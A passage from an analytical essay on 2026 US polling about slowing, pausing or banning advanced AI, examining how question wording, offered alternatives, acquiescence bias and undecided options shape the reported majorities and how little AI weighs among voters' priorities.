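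| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same poll | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls differ in sample, date and wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording, but it can show which explanations fit the numbers.

### The bill poll against the CBS poll

The CBS and Data for Progress results are compatible because one person could consistently give both answers. Someone who uses a chatbot at work but thinks AI companies are reckless could prefer slowing development to stopping it. If a pollster then asks only whether they support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced systems and a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, support is closer to what they want.

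Quinnipiac's figures give a rough idea of how many people this describes. If likely voters think like adults in general, and all of the 30 percent who chose "stop" would support the bill, then the other 38 points of the bill's 68 percent support must come from people who did not choose "stop". They would make up more than half of its supporters. If they all chose "slow down", about four in five of the people who gave that answer would support the bill.

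This is probably because Quinnipiac offered a moderate answer and the bill poll didn't. It is less likely that people saw "stop" as a harsher policy, since Quinnipiac's version lasted only until the systems' safety could be evaluated. The bill has a similar pause and adds a permanent ban.

Politico's result fits this explanation. Its question had no "slow down" option, and removing the middle option should increase support for both sides. In Politico's poll, 48 percent chose a pause, 18 points more than chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's, and 31 percent wanted to continue, compared with the 23 percent in Quinnipiac's who chose neither "stop" nor "slow down". But Politico's question also gave a reason for each answer, and someone who wanted a pause because AI was already doing harm might not have liked an answer that called it "good enough".

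Describing a policy changes what people think they are choosing. Someone who hears only that AI development should stop has to guess what would stop, for how long and on whose orders. The bill's pause covers advanced systems and ends once a regulator has rules in place. The description can also raise or lower support by combining the pause with a ban on superintelligence. A person who cares only about superintelligence may accept the pause to get the ban, while someone like Gary Marcus rejects the whole bill because of the ban. The 68 percent figure can't separate support for the pause from support for the ban.

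The news doesn't explain the difference between the two polls very well. Data for Progress released its results the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most of its interviews probably came before his warning. CBS published its poll after both the resignation and Dario Amodei's first essay on slowing AI. Alarming news should have made people more eager to stop AI, although a chief executive's call to "slow the pace" might have made "slow" the more attractive answer.

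### One ban with two results

A June survey of 1,007 likely voters comes closer to isolating the effect of the alternative offered to a ban. Two of its questions, given in full in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), described the option labelled "Ban" in almost identical words. It would make building AI systems more powerful than existing ones illegal "for the time being", until research proved that they would be safe. When the other option was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent the alternative, but when it was "regulatory guardrails", only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent the alternative.

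In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 percent as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. This is convincing because the same people appear to have answered both questions, and at least 42 percent of them chose the ban in the first but not the second. Those answers are consistent if they preferred guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative offered was regulated data centres instead of unregulated ones.

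A campaigner could therefore truthfully say that 63 percent of voters prefer a ban, and an opponent could truthfully say that 66 percent of the same voters, polled on the same day, prefer something milder.

The wording of the second question did favour guardrails, though. It said that guardrails would address extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control, but named no danger when describing the ban. Respondents who believed that guardrails would address these risks had little reason to go further. Supporters of a ban would reply that nobody knows how to build guardrails that reliable. "No regulation" is also an easy option to beat.

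Data for Progress asked about a bill without offering a milder alternative. Some of the 68 percent would probably have preferred mandatory testing if the pollster had offered it, since 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster proposes

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. People may do it to be polite, to finish the survey sooner, or because they have no firm opinion and the statement sounds reasonable. In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave randomly chosen groups of Americans opposite statements about crime. About 60 percent of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, and about 57 percent of another agreed with the reverse. The groups should have held the same views, so roughly 17 percent of people would apparently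 have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

The AI Policy Institute survey included three statements of this kind. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84 percent that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82 percent that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. When the survey asked people to support or oppose proposals after reading arguments from both sides, support ranged from 55 to 71 percent. Acquiescence may explain some of the gap, but so may the lack of counterarguments to the three statements. The proposals also covered different subjects from the statements.

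The statement about AI smarter than humans is close to what the Future of Life Institute demanded in October 2025. At least 61 percent of respondents agreed with it but did not choose the ban over guardrails. The target matters as well as the format, because "smarter than humans" sounds like a more distant limit than "more powerful than those currently in existence", and a person can sensibly want companies to stop at the first limit but not at the second.

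Asking about one proposal at a time can produce large majorities for incompatible policies, even when the answer options aren't agree or disagree. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated AI development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, so at least 37 percent supported both.

Pollsters can measure acquiescence by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. If 82 percent agreed with the original and 30 percent with the reverse, at least 12 percent would agree with whichever statement they were given.

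People are also less likely to agree to a proposal when the question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac included the phrase "even if it slows down AI development", so its 86 percent is more impressive than support for safety standards with no stated drawback. But in September many people wanted slower development anyway, so for them this was hardly a drawback. A harder test would mention China, which President Trump gives as his reason for opposing a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, 2026).

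### Stated threats, named sponsors and "not sure"

Some questions present the danger as a fact before asking for an opinion. The AI Policy Institute's statement about Congress began with "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems". Someone who doubted the risk but thought Congress might as well look into it had no answer that fit both views, so some of the 84 percent who agreed may not have believed in the risk.

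Estimates of how many people fear extinction also depend heavily on the response scale. Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines the 38 percent who were very concerned with the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 17 percent called it "almost certain" and 20 percent "significant". In a poll of registered voters in late May and early June, 27 percent thought that AI was likely to cause extinction. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

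Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose the agents. A campaign about rogue superintelligence can't assume that everyone in the 73 percent shares its main concern.

Common Dreams doesn't report the exact wording of the bill question, so its readers can't tell whether respondents had just heard about such dangers or knew whose bill it was. Earlier questions about extinction could have raised support, and the sponsors' names could have raised or lowered it. In 2013 the business channel CNBC asked half of a sample about "Obamacare" and the other half about "the Affordable Care Act", two names for the same law. The president's name gave people on both sides a reason to have an opinion. Opposition was 46 percent for "Obamacare" and 37 percent for the official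 name, and support was 29 percent and 22 percent.

Sanders's name might have a similar effect. In the Data for Progress poll, 63 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats supported the bill. If naming Sanders in the question lowered Republican support and raised Democratic support, the total might hardly change, but the claim that the bill appeals to both parties would be much weaker.

Even a "not sure" option can change a poll's results. In *Trump and AI*, 19 percent of likely voters approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 52 percent disapproved and 29 percent weren't sure. Less than two weeks later, 31 percent approved in AP-NORC's poll, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent disapproved, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Among people who gave an opinion, approval was 27 percent in the earlier poll and 32 percent in the later one. Most of the apparent rise in both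 approval and disapproval probably comes from how the polls treated people without a firm view.

The same problem makes it hard to say whether opinion about the speed of AI changed during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent gave that answer in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 percent in September. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents weren't sure. If we leave them out, the share who said "too quickly" was 75 percent in February and 65 percent in September. Perhaps unsure people say "about right" when they have to choose, or perhaps opinion softened despite a year of alarming news.

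Views may also have become more partisan. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's September figures were 76 and 54 percent. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could have persuaded some Republicans, but the wider gap could also reflect differences in how the two organisations recruit and question people.

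Repeating the same question is a better way to detect change. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 percent in April 2025 to 64 percent in March 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected more harm than good in daily life then barely changed between March and September, when it was 53 percent. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. So opinion had already worsened before Coxon resigned or anyone called for a freeze.

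### The missing test of the words

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear "slow", "pause", "freeze" or "ban" in otherwise identical questions. The same is true of "superintelligence", "AGI" and "smarter-than-human AI". YouGov's 2023 experiment on the pause letter used "pause" in every version, and the AI Policy Institute kept the word "ban" while changing the alternative.

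The institute's "ban" was also a halt until researchers could prove that more powerful systems were safe, which PauseAI would call a pause. Calling it a pause might have raised support above the 21 percent it received when the alternative was guardrails, but the survey can't be used to estimate by how much. The drop from 63 to 21 percent shows that changing the alternative can greatly reduce support even when the word for the demand stays the same.

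Researchers could test both parts of a campaign name together by describing one policy to everybody and randomly combining one of four demand words with one of three target words. This gives 12 wordings, but they could compare everyone who saw "pause" with everyone who saw "ban", whatever the target. With about 9,800 respondents, 2,450 would see each demand word, enough for a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference, and more than 3,200 would see each target word. Comparing every pair of words would require a somewhat larger sample, because more comparisons create more opportunities for a chance result.

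Some combinations would sound odd. "Freeze superintelligence" suggests that superintelligence already exists, and "ban" may confuse people who have just read that the policy is temporary. These reactions would be useful to a campaign because it has to choose a whole name. But researchers would need to check what respondents thought the policy was, since "ban" might lose support only because people took the policy to be a permanent one.

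### AI among voters' issues

A large majority for slowing AI has little political force if people vote on other issues. Half of the registered voters in the poll for Bores's organisation thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers the poll that found 27 percent expecting extinction, in which only 6 percent of 3,008 respondents named AI as one of their two top issues.

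A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two priorities. About 2 percent of all voters thought extinction was likely and did put AI in their top two. They make up about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, though because of rounding the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 percent. Among voters in general, the figure was 6 percent. People who say AI will probably cause human extinction therefore seem only slightly more likely, if at all, to treat it as a political priority.

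Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. Some people who call extinction likely may also not quite believe it, since answering a poll takes little effort and doesn't commit them to act.

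AP-NORC asked about priorities within AI policy, and about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Because respondents didn't have to weigh AI against the cost of living or health care, the result measures agreement more than salience. In June, 74 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this forecast doesn't show what would decide their own votes.

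The autumn polls all surveyed Americans, who are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. The most common answer overall was "equally concerned and excited", a middle option that many polls leave out. Seismic's five-country survey found that AI had low salience outside the United States too.

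AI entered the campaigns for the November midterm elections largely through data centres. Ortutay and Sanders report that these had a prominent role in major races. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan in August, partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. He also wanted a pause on developing AI models. But a voter who opposes a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills or water, so support for such a candidate isn't necessarily support for a pause.

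An issue can also matter to voters without helping either party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. A voter who cared about AI but saw no difference between the candidates would have had to choose on other grounds. Pre-election polls can't show whether AI changed any result in November. Finding out would take surveys asking people why they voted as they did, or a comparison of otherwise similar districts with and without a data centre dispute.
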